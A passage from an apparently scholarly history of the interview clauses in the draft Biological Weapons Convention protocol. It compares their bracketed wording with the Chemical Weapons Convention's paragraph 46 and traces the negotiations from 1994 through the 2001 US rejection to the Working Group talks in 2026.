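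American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, and Russian teams made return visits in early 1994. The process then stalled because the three governments never agreed on terms for visits to military sites. The joint statement had left those visits to a working group, which was to consider giving inspectors the same powers there. Interviews at civilian institutes could not remove suspicions about military laboratories that the inspectors had no right to enter.

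### The mandate of 1994

A special conference of the convention's members met in Geneva from 19 to 30 September 1994 to decide what to do with the VEREX findings. It was the first opportunity to weigh the technical work against political interests. The governments' proposals, collected by Pearson, differed widely. Germany, speaking for the European Union, wanted information visits to declared facilities, short-notice inspections and investigations of alleged use. Brazil wanted to keep routine inspections to a minimum and reserve them for the most sensitive sites, such as military defence programmes. The United States proposed that on-site measures should, among other things, strengthen confidence in the information states exchanged.

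The conference created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for strengthening the convention. These proposals could form part of a legally binding agreement. The group's mandate, quoted in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024), required it to consider a system of measures to promote compliance, including those from the VEREX report "as appropriate". The negotiators could therefore include interviewing, but they did not have to.

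The mandate, as Dando and Whitby quote it, also called for measures that were reliable, cost-effective and non-discriminatory between states. They had to be "as non-intrusive as possible", provided that the system still worked effectively. Governments could therefore cite the mandate either to oppose interviews as intrusive or to support them as part of an effective system. The VEREX findings supported both positions. Interviews require no samples and little equipment, but they may interrupt work and reveal secrets, and they are of little use if the host controls every answer. The mandate added that the measures "should not lead to abuse". When the Ad Hoc Group began drafting interview clauses, this gave host governments another argument for restricting what inspectors could ask.

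## The interview clauses of the draft biological weapons protocol, 1995 to 2001

The Ad Hoc Group began work in Geneva in 1995 under Tibor Tóth, who had also chaired VEREX. Its negotiators drafted separate interview rules for three kinds of inspection. In a transparency visit, a small team would spend a day or two at a randomly selected facility that its government had declared, without any accusation against that government. A field investigation would cover a whole district to look into a suspicious event, such as an unexplained outbreak of disease. A facility investigation would examine a single site where another state suspected a breach, much like a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty.

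All three sets of rules appear in the February 2000 draft, printed in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000). Delegates from 52 member states took part in that month's session. The draft calls the host the "visited" State Party during a visit and the "receiving" State Party during an investigation.

### How to read the square brackets

The draft was a rolling text, which the delegates revised session by session. They put square brackets around words that at least one delegation was not ready to accept. The clause on facility investigations, for example, allows inspectors to interview relevant staff "[with their explicit consent]". Keeping or deleting those words would decide whether an employee could decline an interview.

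Consecutive brackets hold competing versions, as in the notice of "[2] [7] [30]" working days before a transparency visit. Brackets can also sit inside larger brackets, as in the clause on witnesses who have left the area under investigation. Delegations disputed both whether to include that clause and how strict to make it.

The brackets do not show which delegations asked for them. Words outside brackets were not necessarily agreed, because the text opens with a note that it does not imply agreement on scope or content. Still, if a sentence no longer had brackets after several years of talks, no delegation was marking an objection to it at that point.

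### From working papers to draft articles

South Africa took an early interest in investigations. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's list of documents for July 1996 includes South African papers on how to investigate alleged use and how that differs from investigating an unusual outbreak. A South African delegate, Peter Goosen, later steered the talks on the investigations annex.

An early version of the interview rules appears in a paper attached to the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) for its March 1997 session. The paper came from the talks on compliance measures led by the British delegate Sir Michael Weston. Under its tentative wording, inspectors "could" interview relevant personnel at a suspected site with host representatives present. One bracketed sentence would have let interviewees refuse any question to protect commercial or national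 security information. Another would have required interviews to follow set guidelines. The paper had no procedure for written replies, so inspectors would have had no further step after a refusal.

By October the group was working on draft treaty articles, printed in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) for its eighth session. For facility investigations the drafters had copied most of paragraph 46 of the chemical treaty, including the relevance objection and the written reply procedure. They also made a large addition, allowing the host to object to questions that "impinge on sensitive national security or commercial proprietary data". The employee's own right to refuse was gone, and the government could invoke the same grounds of secrecy instead. The whole clause was in brackets.

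Britain probably contributed to these provisions. In July 1997 it submitted several short papers, including *Implementation by the investigation team of specific on-site activities* (1997) and *Access/conduct of investigations including measures to guard against abuse* (1997). Their titles repeat headings from the March paper almost word for word, which suggests that Britain was offering text for those sections. It may have proposed the written reply procedure, the secrecy objection or both, but the drafts do not attribute either to any state.

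Progress on field investigations was slower. In September 1998 delegations still disagreed about what to call them, and the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Working paper on annex D, investigations* (1998) put both "field" and "of alleged use" in brackets. By February 2000 the heading was simply "Field investigations".

The clause on interviews at suspected facilities changed as follows. Square brackets mark provisions still in dispute, here and in the later table.

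| | March 1997 | October 1997 | February 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' power | "could interview" | ["shall have the right to interview"] | "may interview" |
| Host's consent | [team asks for it] | not required | [required] |
| Employee's consent | not required | not required | [required] |
| Who may object to a question | [employee, to protect secrets] | [host, on relevance or secrecy] | host, on relevance or secrecy |
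| Written reply procedure | none | [yes] | yes |

By 2000 the clause on secrecy objections was no longer in brackets, which marked disputed text. Governments had apparently come to tolerate a broad right for the host to stop questions, but they still could not agree whether an employee could refuse to be interviewed at all.

All three versions keep paragraph 46's limit on what inspectors may request but leave out the host's duty to supply the information. No footnote in the drafts mentions the omission, although that duty gives a chemical weapons inspector's questions most of their legal force.

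### Transparency visits

Proposals for visiting sites without an accusation became much milder during the negotiations. In March 1997 the working paper described "non-challenge visits" as a deterrent and suggested that short notice might surprise a violator. The October draft listed interviewing first among the main activities for visits. A team sent to clarify a declaration would also have had the right to ask about other parts of the site if this helped it understand the declaration.

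By February 2000 the visits were to be "confidence-building in nature", and some delegations wanted 30 working days' notice. Delegations had not agreed on what to call them, or on whether they should cover all declared facilities or only biological defence sites and laboratories at the highest safety level.

American opposition helps explain the change. The Acronym Institute, which followed the negotiations, reported that the US position closely matched that of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main trade association of research-based drug companies. The association opposed every kind of visit except an investigation after a substantiated accusation, partly because it feared losing confidential business information. The institute added that the association did not necessarily speak for all of American industry, but that its strong stance let the US government cite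 industry's concerns when arguing against random visits.

The Director-General of the new organisation would send at most four people on a visit, all full-time staff and none of them nationals of the host. They would have up to two working days, unless the host agreed to more. Facility staff would brief them and take them on a tour of no more than two hours, and the team could then propose interviews. The February 2000 draft leaves the nature and extent of access inside the facility to the host's discretion.

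Paragraph 38 of the section on these visits divides the people whom inspectors might interview into two groups: those responsible for the activities behind the declaration, "or their representatives", and other staff who could settle a specific factual point.

Interviews with the first group require the employee's consent. The brackets enclose the entire sentence, not only the words about consent, so if states had deleted the bracketed text, they would have removed the inspectors' main right to ask for an interview as well as the employee's right to decline. The phrase "or their representatives" is also a weakness, because it would allow a laboratory director who compiled the figures to send a colleague who had only read them.

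For the second group, other staff such as technicians, delegations had two bracketed options, both of which require the host government's permission for interviews. Under one, the team may interview these staff at the host's discretion. Under the other, the host "may make available" such staff, so the host chooses from the start whom to offer.

A representative of the host attends every interview. Under paragraph 31, the host may object to a question that is irrelevant to the visit's objectives or would compromise commercial or national security information. Neither provision has brackets of its own, but the provision in paragraph 32 on how inspectors can respond to an objection does. They can state why the question is relevant, and the team leader can ask the host to reconsider, but they cannot put the question in writing and expect a reply.

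The same bracketed passage lets the team note in its final report any refusal "without any justification given". This could mean the team may report only unexplained refusals, or that it may report a refusal but must leave out the host's reasons. The first reading seems more natural, and it would let a host keep a refusal out of the report by giving any reason at all.

The host also receives copies of all information the team collects. Delegations had not decided whether inspectors could bring tape recorders. Without them, an employee's exact words might be recorded only in the notes of four visitors, some or all of whom might be relying on an interpreter provided by the host.

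These limits are easier to defend for a transparency visit than they would be for an investigation, because nobody has accused the host of anything and the mandate covers little beyond the declaration. If the host cannot allow an activity that the team proposes, it must make every reasonable effort to provide another way to fulfil the mandate. A team checking whether a declared fermenter holds 100 litres or 1,000 probably does not need to speak privately with the operator. But interviews under these limits could do little more than help inspectors check the declaration.

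### Field investigations

A field investigation could last up to 30 days, a figure still in brackets, and delegations proposed capping its area at 500, 1,500 or 15,000 square kilometres. Most useful witnesses would be farmers, patients, nurses and local officials, so a right to interview "facility personnel", as in paragraph 46, would not have covered them. The closest model was the Chemical Weapons Convention's separate interview rule for alleged attacks.

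The February 2000 draft covers people who saw an incident or know about it, people who may have been exposed, and owners or keepers of animals and plants that may have been exposed. It also covers others, such as government officials and the staff of medical, veterinary, pharmaceutical and agricultural institutions. All of them must consent to be interviewed, and the draft requires "explicit" consent from nearly all of them.

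The October 1997 version gave "[agreement]" and "[written consent]" as alternatives for eyewitnesses and people who might have been exposed, so "explicit consent" in the later draft looks like a compromise. The later draft does not define the term, but it requires informed written consent for medical examinations, which suggests that clear spoken consent would be enough for an interview.

Representatives of the host attend and, "if possible and appropriate", assist "[, unless the individual concerned indicates otherwise]". The bracketed words would let a witness ask the representatives to leave; if the words were dropped, the representatives would stay, as under paragraph 46. Negotiators were thus seriously considering private interviews, at least for people affected by an outbreak. The same words follow all three passages on who attends, but they are missing from the clause on facility investigations,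 where the witness is most likely to be accusing an employer or the state.

Interviews would not have been fully private even if the words had stayed. Where relevant, the team has to give advance notice of when it wants to interview specific individuals, so officials may already know whom it will see. A witness who asks the official to leave also draws attention to herself.

The notes would then reach the government by another route. Under the general rules for investigations, the host can request copies of all information the team has recorded. The host also receives the interim report within 30 days of the end of on-site work, and the report's supporting evidence includes interview records. The interview clauses do not exempt private interviews from these rules or protect witnesses from reprisal. By contrast, the draft requires "the most stringent protection measures" for medical information,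 so inspectors would have had to guard it more carefully than witness testimony.

The host could also ask the team to delete from its preliminary findings any information the host considered unrelated to the mandate. Delegations disagreed about whether the team would have to comply or could keep the disputed information as confidential. Mandatory deletion would have let a government remove part of a witness's account by calling it irrelevant.

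Under paragraph 26, the host "or the person being interviewed" may object to a question as irrelevant or as touching on sensitive security or commercial data. The paragraph does not list fear of reprisal or self-incrimination as grounds. It appears under the heading for officials and institutional staff, but its wording is general, and a later paragraph treats it as part of the rules for every field interview.

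The procedure after an objection suits a government better than a witness. The team leader may send the disputed question to the host state for a written reply, with an explanation of its relevance. If a nurse declines to say which patients came from the army camp, the inspectors can send the same question to the government that runs the camp, though she might well prefer that they didn't. The team's report may note refusals by the host state, but the clause does not mention refusals by witnesses, which at least spares the nurse a formal record of hers.

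The draft protocol's rules on interpreters are a small improvement on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the host provides or arranges interpretation. In field interviews under the draft, the investigation team provides the interpreter, "or, where requested", the host does. A team with its own interpreter doesn't have to rely on a government's translation of what a farmer said.

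The last paragraph, 28, covers witnesses outside the investigation area. Patients may have gone to a hospital in the capital, or a government could move witnesses away. If the team establishes that it needs to interview such a person to fulfil its mandate, it may give the host the person's name, with medical or epidemiological information showing why the interview is needed. The host must then enable the interview as soon as possible.

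The whole paragraph is in brackets, and so are several words inside it. One bracketed phrase would limit the paragraph to people who normally live in the area, which would exclude a visiting military scientist. Another would reduce the host's duty to making "every reasonable effort". The requirement for medical or epidemiological reasons is also easier to meet for a missing patient than for a missing official who signed an order. Even so, the paragraph goes further than paragraph 46, under which the host has no duty to produce anyone who is absent.

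### Facility investigations

In a facility investigation, the team has 84 hours, as in a chemical challenge inspection, and may interview "any relevant personnel of the facility". The October 1997 version used the phrase "any relevant personnel", which could have included a ministry official or a supplier. The later wording excludes both. The host can also argue that a particular employee is not "relevant" because they have nothing useful to say.

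Bracketed text in paragraph 33 would make interviews and the other on-site activities depend on the host's "appropriate consent", and separate bracketed text in paragraph 34 would require the employee's explicit consent. If both had stayed, inspectors would have needed consent from the accused government and from the person they wanted to question. Removing both would have left inspectors in a position close to the one in paragraph 46.

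Requiring the host's consent is more damaging, because it would give a state suspected of a violation a veto over the questioning of its own staff. The employee's consent is easier to justify, since an unwilling witness is unlikely to help and an explicit right to decline would settle a point that paragraph 46 leaves to national law.

But the right to decline an interview could also help a guilty host government. It could tell its employees to decline, and the refusals would then appear to be theirs. The interview clause allows the team to report a refusal by the host, so a government might avoid such a report by having its staff refuse instead. Consent protects employees only if their employer cannot dictate their answer, and nothing in the clause prevents the employer from doing so.

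Host representatives attend every interview, and the employee cannot send them away. They may include "a legal advisor and/or a senior member of the facility staff". As the sentence is worded, these people represent the host state, so the lawyer is there for the government. An employee could therefore be interviewed in front of a government lawyer and her own director, and she has no right under the draft to a lawyer of her own. A director can help when a junior scientist doesn't know an answer, but his presence would make it very hard for her to contradict his earlier briefing.

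The host also learns in advance whom the inspectors want to see. After the opening briefing, which covers the availability of staff, the team writes a plan outlining its activities and the personnel it wants access to. It must give the host this plan before work starts, along with advance notice of interview requests. Notice is reasonable because laboratory staff may be in the middle of an experiment in protective clothing, but it also gives managers time to rehearse the answers.

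The team may not split into more than two subgroups without the host's agreement, so it would need permission to question five technicians at once, before they could compare notes. Staff may meanwhile leave the site, and the team may not inspect them or their private cars, as in a challenge inspection.

The procedures for written replies and for reporting refusals are much like those in paragraph 46. Unlike the clause on field investigations, this clause does not give interviewees a right to object.

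### The clauses beside paragraph 46

| | Paragraph 46 | Transparency visit | Field investigation | Facility investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom may inspectors question? | any facility personnel | [those responsible for declared activities, or their representatives]; other staff if the host allows | witnesses, people exposed, owners of animals or plants, officials and others; [people outside the area] | any relevant personnel of the facility |
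| Whose consent? | none stated | [employee's]; host's for other staff | interviewee's | [employee's]; [host's] |
| Who is in the room? | host representative | host representative | host representative [unless the interviewee indicates otherwise] | host representatives, possibly including a lawyer or senior manager |
| What may inspectors ask? | what the inspection needs; host may object on relevance | what the mandate needs; host may object on relevance or secrecy | what the mandate needs; host or interviewee may object on relevance or secrecy | what the mandate needs; host may object on relevance or secrecy |
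| What follows a refusal? | written question to host; team may report refusal | [team may argue relevance and report some refusals] | written question to host; team may report host's refusal | written question to host; team may report host's refusal |
| Who receives the record? | host may have copies | host receives copies | host may have copies, and sees interview records in the interim report | host may have copies |

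The biological drafts were more favorable than the chemical treaty to the person interviewed, especially outside facilities. They were less favorable to inspectors almost everywhere, except for the wider range of witnesses in a field investigation and the disputed option of privacy. Their rules on the record of the interview were nearly the same as the chemical treaty's, and an employee interviewed under the rules in any of the four columns has to assume that the government will read what she said.

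### Objecting on grounds of secrecy

The new right to object on grounds of national security or commercial secrecy was the most significant addition, because it applies to all three kinds of inspection and lets a host block a question even if it is plainly relevant.

Suppose a company makes a veterinary vaccine, and another state suspects it of producing a weapon. Inspectors ask the production manager which strain was in the largest fermenter in June and how the plant dried it. They need the answers, which may help to show whether the product was a vaccine or a weapon, but competitors would want them too. Under paragraph 46, the host could object only that the question was irrelevant, which would be hard to maintain, and it would also have a duty to supply the information, if only in writing. Under the biological draft, the host can accept that the question is relevant and still object that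 the answer would reveal a trade secret.

The draft's interview clause is considerably more favourable to the host than the rules for a chemical challenge inspection, which require a state that protects its secrets to offer other ways to settle the suspicion. The clause lets an official interrupt a single question on the spot, and the host decides for itself whether the objection applies. Commercial secrets have the same standing as military ones. The test for objecting is looser in investigations, where the suspicion is more serious, than in transparency visits. In an investigation, the question need only "impinge on" sensitive data, whereas in a visit it has to "compromise" them.

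Inspectors mainly lose the ability to test the objection. They can judge relevance from the mandate and the evidence they have collected, but they cannot easily judge whether an answer contains a trade secret without hearing it. In biology, true and false claims of secrecy may also look alike, since an honest vaccine company and a weapons plant would both want to keep their strains and production methods secret.

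The change is defensible because drug companies had real secrets, and without some protection their governments might have rejected interviews altogether. A host that objects openly on grounds of secrecy also tells the inspectors more than one that pretends a good question is irrelevant. The inspectors then know that an answer exists, and may be able to find it in a production log or ask the host for a sample.

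The written explanation of relevance makes up for little of what the inspectors lost. Paragraph 46 already required the team leader to state why a question was relevant, and the draft mostly adds that the statement must be in writing. The written record does let later readers of the report compare the inspectors' reasons with the host's, and a government may find it awkward to refuse a precise question about one fermenter in one month.

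An explanation of why a question is relevant may persuade a host that called it irrelevant, but a host that says the answer is secret can accept the explanation and still refuse. The draft sets no deadline for the host's reply and does not require the reply to contain the missing information. By explaining the question, the inspectors also show the host what they suspect and why.

The same draft contained a better remedy in its rules for field investigations. If national security or commercial secrecy prevents inspectors from observing something directly, the host has to provide "equivalent information" by other means. The interview clauses have no such requirement and leave the matter to the protocol's general rules on access. A matching rule for interviews could have required the host of the vaccine plant to show in another way that the June batch was harmless, perhaps by giving inspectors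 a sample or letting them examine the batch record under confidentiality rules.

Negotiators looked for a general limit on secrecy claims. The February 2000 draft includes a bracketed article giving every state an unqualified right to protect commercial and national security information. A later proposal, also bracketed and printed by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, would have barred a state from using this right "to conceal evasion of its obligations". The chemical treaty has a similar rule for challenge inspections. The proposed rule would have made a dishonest objection unlawful, but inspectors would still have needed other evidence to show that it was dishonest.

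## The compromise text of 2001, its rejection and the talks since

The last complete draft of the protocol kept the rule against using secrecy to hide a breach. According to Rissanen's report on the Geneva talks, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001), the rolling text contained around 1,400 brackets by early 2001. Several delegations, including South Africa and the European Union, had asked Tóth to write a full text of his own, and he had been trying out compromises in private meetings since the previous July. He issued his draft, usually known as the composite text, on 30 March (BWC Ad Hoc Group, *Protocol to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, 2001). It ran to 210 pages and had no brackets, because Tóth had chosen a wording wherever delegations disagreed.

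### What became of the interview clauses

In *The Composite Protocol Text*, the British academics Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) compared the new draft with the rolling text article by article. They found the detailed rules for transparency visits "essentially the same" and the investigations annex "largely based" on the earlier one, with compromises replacing bracketed text. Seth Brugger, an editor at *Arms Control Today*, summarised the draft for American readers.

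Neither the comparison nor the summary explains how Tóth resolved the bracketed text on the questions that mattered most to a witness: whether an employee had to consent to an interview, whether a witness to an outbreak could ask officials to leave, and whether inspectors could reach someone who had left the area. Provisions already free of brackets probably carried over, since Pearson and colleagues describe the composite text as firmly based on that language. These would include the attendance of host representatives, the host's right to object on grounds of relevance or secrecy and, in investigations, the written reply procedure.

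Tóth's decisions on related disputes are better documented. The accounts by Pearson and colleagues and by Brugger, in *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, show that several of these decisions would have affected interviews regardless of how the consent clause was worded.

| Disputed point | Composite text | Consequence for an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | states may protect commercial and security information, but not to conceal a breach | an objection made to hide a violation would itself break the protocol |
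| Access during an investigation | team and host negotiate, and the host makes the final decision | the host could keep inspectors out of a building and away from the staff inside |
| Voice recorders on a transparency visit | team may normally bring them, but the host decides on their use | an exact record depends on the host |
| Notice of a transparency visit | 14 days | managers have two weeks to brief staff |
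| Observers at an investigation | must protect any confidential information they acquire | an observer may not freely pass on an answer that contains trade secrets |

The host's final say on access was the most important of these choices. A year earlier, delegations were still arguing over whether interviews at a suspected facility should require the host's consent. The composite text obliged the host to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance and to enable the team to complete its mandate, but it also let the host decide the nature and extent of access. If interviews counted as part of access, as they do in the American reading of the chemical treaty's rules for challenge inspections, an accused government could refuse them even if employees were willing to talk.

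A host that gave less than full access had to make "every reasonable and feasible effort" to demonstrate compliance by other means. This could have partly filled the gap that secrecy objections left in the interview clauses. However, the duty applied to restrictions on access, and a host could have argued that declining to answer a question did not restrict access.

Other provisions made interviews more necessary and perhaps harder to hold. The host could refuse all sampling during a facility investigation, which would have left the team to rely on what it saw, read and heard. The team also had to begin with the least intrusive methods and go further only as its mandate required. A host that regarded questioning as intrusive could therefore ask inspectors to study the records first, which would have used up some of the 84 hours.

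The host would have had to provide access within 108 hours of being notified, about half a day less than the longest period the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a challenge inspection.

### How often inspectors could have asked questions

The composite text capped all visits at 120 a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 of these would be transparency visits, and most of the rest would help governments that had asked for assistance. No state would receive more than seven transparency visits in a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Each transparency visit would last two working days, so a facility that received the maximum would have inspectors on site for about six days in five years, unless its government asked them to stay longer and give technical help.

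The protocol would have covered far fewer sites than the chemical treaty, so the cap is less restrictive than it looks. Pearson and colleagues cited estimates of tens of declared facilities for each European country, whereas Britain had declared more than 550 plants at over 150 sites under the chemical treaty. But the composite text exempted many large producers of drugs and antibiotics from transparency visits until at least the first review conference, due within five years of the protocol's entry into force. Until then, their staff would not have been interviewed on such visits, although an investigation could still have reached them.

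A third kind of visit was for unclear declarations. If letters and a meeting did not settle the matter and the state failed to offer a visit within 21 days, the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, could vote to impose one. The host would get seven days' notice and the same protections as in a transparency visit, so inspectors would still depend on its discretion once inside.

Investigations of suspected breaches needed either the council's approval or its failure to stop them:

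| Investigation | Council vote |
|---|---|
| Field investigation of alleged use, on the requesting state's territory | goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against |
| Field investigation of alleged use, on another state's territory | goes ahead unless a simple majority votes against |
| Field investigation of an outbreak, on the requesting state's territory | goes ahead unless two-thirds vote against |
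| Field investigation of an outbreak, on another state's territory | needs a simple majority in favour |
| Facility investigation | needs a simple majority in favour |

All these majorities counted only members present and voting, so abstentions would not have blocked a facility investigation. An investigation would still have been much harder to start than a chemical challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. The accusing state would have had to secure the votes it needed before inspectors could interview any laboratory staff, and the suspected facility could have used the extra time to move people or agree on a story.

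Inspectors could reach farmers, patients and nurses more easily, at least after an alleged attack, because a field investigation then went ahead by default. If they found that a facility was directly relevant, the council or one of the states concerned could also request a facility investigation, which needed its own vote.

### Reactions in Geneva

Tóth told delegates that he had meant to make "all delegations unhappy". On 23 April, the first day of the next session, ten statements supported the text as a basis for further work. China, Iran and Pakistan wanted to treat it as reference material and keep negotiating from the rolling text. Russia found some points good and others unacceptable. Brugger's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* reports that China called the text discriminatory and complained that it handled some issues badly, including clarification visits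 and the voting rules for investigations.

Support grew over the next three weeks, and by 11 May some forty countries had backed the text. In a joint statement, ten of them, including Brazil, South Africa and the Netherlands, said they had concerns about parts of it but called it the basis for finishing the talks. Seven others, including China, Cuba, Iran and Indonesia, called for an immediate return to the rolling text. The session ended with a formula both sides could accept, which described the rolling text as "the underlying basis for negotiations" while work continued on Tóth's draft.

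Before the last week of the session, Tóth had drawn up a list of six subjects that needed more attention, based on what delegations had told him:

- definitions
- certain aspects of declarations
- visits, both random and for clarification
- transfers of biological materials and technology
- decisions on whether to launch an investigation
- the conditions for the protocol's entry into force

Interviews were not on the list, so the interview clauses do not seem to have been a main obstacle in the spring of 2001. Governments may have found Tóth's wording acceptable, or they may have thought it pointless to argue over who could attend an interview before they knew whether a visit or investigation would take place.

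The United States said almost nothing in the formal meetings, because the new George W. Bush administration was reviewing its policy. On the last day, its delegation thanked Tóth for explaining his text but added that it interpreted several provisions differently. Iran warned that it would not make concessions only to see another country undo the whole agreement at the last stage.

### The American rejection

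The final negotiating session opened on 23 July. Over the first two days, delegates speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks said the composite text should be the basis for the political decisions needed to adopt a protocol. Pearson, Dando and Sims give this count in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, their reply to the US speech that followed. On 25 July, after two more countries had spoken in favour, Ambassador Donald Mahley said the United States had concluded that the current approach was "not, in our view, capable of achieving the mandate" of the group.

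Dando and Whitby (2024) quote Mahley's overarching concern, the difficulty of designing a mechanism suited to biological weapons. He argued that methods that had worked for other kinds of weapons would not work for biological ones. In his view, the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a government that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States would therefore not support the text, even with changes.

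These objections were to the whole system, and the interview clauses were rejected with the rest of it. Removing the requirement for the employee's consent or allowing private interviews would not have resolved the objections, and neither would giving hosts more control, since Mahley had ruled out amendments.

His two main complaints, that inspections would be too weak to find violations and that they would expose secrets, can both be true if honest and dishonest hosts behave differently. An honest company may reveal something valuable when it answers the inspectors' questions, while a weapons laboratory uses every objection available and reveals nothing. The interview rules in the rolling text were open to this criticism because they let the host decide when a secret was at stake.

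### The case for the protocol

Pearson and colleagues answered that the text should be compared with the convention as it stood, which provided for no visits and no investigations of facilities. Nobody had ever used the right to complain to the UN Security Council. By that comparison, even an interview with a government official in the room would have been a gain. The United States applied a higher standard, asking whether the system could actually verify compliance, so the two sides were partly arguing about how much a system must achieve to be worth having.

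The defenders also argued that the protocol would make violations easier to detect. Declarations, visits and public information would give a violator more and more statements to keep consistent, and some would eventually contradict each other. Pearson and colleagues compared assessing compliance to a jigsaw puzzle, in which inspectors do not need every piece as long as the pieces they have clearly come from the same picture.

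This is a good argument for interviews, though it is weaker if one government supplies most of the information, as it could when its officials attended every interview at a facility. Several people answering questions would still find it harder to maintain a cover story than one office filling in forms, and a government planning a secret programme could not be sure they would all succeed.

It is harder to judge how close the negotiators were to agreement. The 50 states counted as supporters backed Tóth's text as a basis for decisions, and they could do so while still wanting changes. In May, with only 25 negotiating days left, Rissanen described positions on the main open issues as still very entrenched, with export controls and entry into force the worst. But Pearson and colleagues found the legal articles almost identical to agreed wording in the rolling text, so the negotiators were closer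 than the number of brackets suggested. The countries that favoured the rolling text had also begun to comment on Tóth's draft. By the summer, negotiators seem to have been close to agreeing on how to conduct an inspection, but agreement on trade in biotechnology was much less certain.

After the American speech, the group could not agree on a report of what had happened, and the session ended in August without one. Rissanen (2001), in *BWC Protocol Bulletin*, quoted a diplomat who said they had "reached a stage when we start disagreeing even over consensus language". At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the other members were so angry that the conference adjourned for a year.

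### Verification talks after 2001

When the conference resumed in November 2002, members settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects, such as national laws and the security of dangerous microbes. Delegates exchanged ideas at these meetings but had no authority to negotiate a treaty, so nobody returned to the interview clauses.

Some governments still wanted a binding agreement, though not necessarily one with inspections. In December 2015 Armenia, Belarus, China and Russia proposed a new working group to draft legal measures by consensus. Their proposal left out routine visits, one of the hardest issues of the 1990s, according to IDSA (2016), an article from an Indian defence institute. If states had adopted it, inspectors would have had no routine visits during which to interview employees of declared laboratories.

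*Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the tools members have for judging compliance without a protocol. Some are legally binding, some are political commitments and some are voluntary. The study describes verification, a further layer, as "elusive". Each government has so far had to rely on its own resources to assess the others, and the convention gives it no right to question another government's scientists.

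The UN Secretary-General's investigation of alleged attacks is the only international procedure under which interviews about biological weapons could still take place. Investigators need the cooperation of the state where they work. Under UNODA's guidance, they should name a lead interviewer and a second person to record the answers, and adapt existing medical and veterinary questionnaires to the case. Because the procedure covers only alleged use, it provides no access to a laboratory suspected of making a weapon but not linked to an attack.

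Verification returned to the formal agenda in December 2022, when the convention's Ninth Review Conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. The group's subjects include compliance and verification, and it may consider legally binding measures. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2023), a network that publishes daily reports on the convention's meetings, called the inclusion of the words "compliance" and "verification" a "step change". It also noted that governments disagreed about what the words meant.

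The group has moved slowly. Its chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, prepared the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025) for adoption at the seventh session in December 2025, but delegates did not adopt it. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2026) reported that they marked up a multi-coloured version and continued on days left over from another meeting, and that the chairman circulated a further draft before the eighth session in early 2026.

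The colours serve roughly the same purpose as the square brackets in the rolling text, with green marking wording that delegations have agreed. By the ninth session, in August 2026, most of the draft was green or yellow, but CBW Events reported that difficult issues remained. Agreement on each paragraph is also provisional, so if states fail to agree on the whole document, none of them has to stand by the parts it accepted.

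On 20 August the chairman told delegates that they had seven full working days left before the Working Group was due to finish in December (United Nations, *7th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, 2026, automatic transcript). Near the end of the ninth session, delegates agreed on paragraphs about a new system for reviewing scientific developments, including how to fill vacancies on its reporting committee (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2026). The session ended without a final report, and delegations planned to keep working on the text before the tenth session.

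States have not yet agreed that the Biological Weapons Convention should have inspectors, so any rules on whom inspectors could question must wait for at least one more negotiation. The Ad Hoc Group had a bracketed interview clause for suspected facilities by October 1997, less than three years after it started work. On 7 December 2026 the Working Group was meeting in Geneva again. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told it by video that biological weapons could cause "a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

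## Interviews in practice: chemical plants, Iraq and Syria

No inspector ever questioned anyone under the draft biological protocol, so evidence on how interview rules work has to come from other inspections. Chemical weapons inspectors have visited industrial plants since 1997 under paragraph 46, which requires a host representative to be present at interviews. UN inspectors in Iraq worked under Security Council resolutions, the last of which gave them a right to private interviews. In Syria, OPCW teams have questioned victims, officials and, since the fall of the Assad government in December 2024, former staff of the weapons programme.

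### Routine visits to chemical plants

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a national authority, the government office that receives the inspectors. India's national authority, NACWC, trains its escort officers with a manual, *Chemical Industry Inspections*. Inspectors at an Indian plant may ask questions, examine records of the declared activities and request photographs. The treaty lets the host country decide whether to send escorts, but Indian law requires them. An enforcement officer "shall accompany" the team, observe everything it does to verify the declaration, and clear up any ambiguity.

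The officer therefore listens to the answers and also gives some. According to the NACWC manual, the escort team provides clarifications "in consultation with the Facility personnel". If the stores ledger doesn't match the declaration, an inspector may hear the explanation from an official who has just conferred with the stores manager. That is quick and probably good enough for a clerical error, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the manager was worried about something.

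Disputes between inspectors and plant operators over questions mostly turn into disputes over clarification. If an ambiguity concerns access or the company's secrets, the Indian escorts are to set up a formal process to resolve it, guided by the convention and the decisions of its members. If that fails, the inspectors record the ambiguity in their report, and the Technical Secretariat in The Hague later takes it up with the national authority in New Delhi. If no ambiguities remain, the report goes into the archive.

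Most inspections give hosts and inspectors little reason to dispute questions. The manual describes inspections at the lowest-risk plants as usually "in the nature of a site tour". The team checks that the plant's activities match its declaration and that the most dangerous chemicals are absent. Because the OPCW keeps the reports confidential, outsiders can't tell how often hosts have objected to questions or teams have insisted on written replies. A lack of reported disputes could mean that companies answer freely, or that inspectors have learned to avoid questions that cause trouble.

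### Challenge inspections

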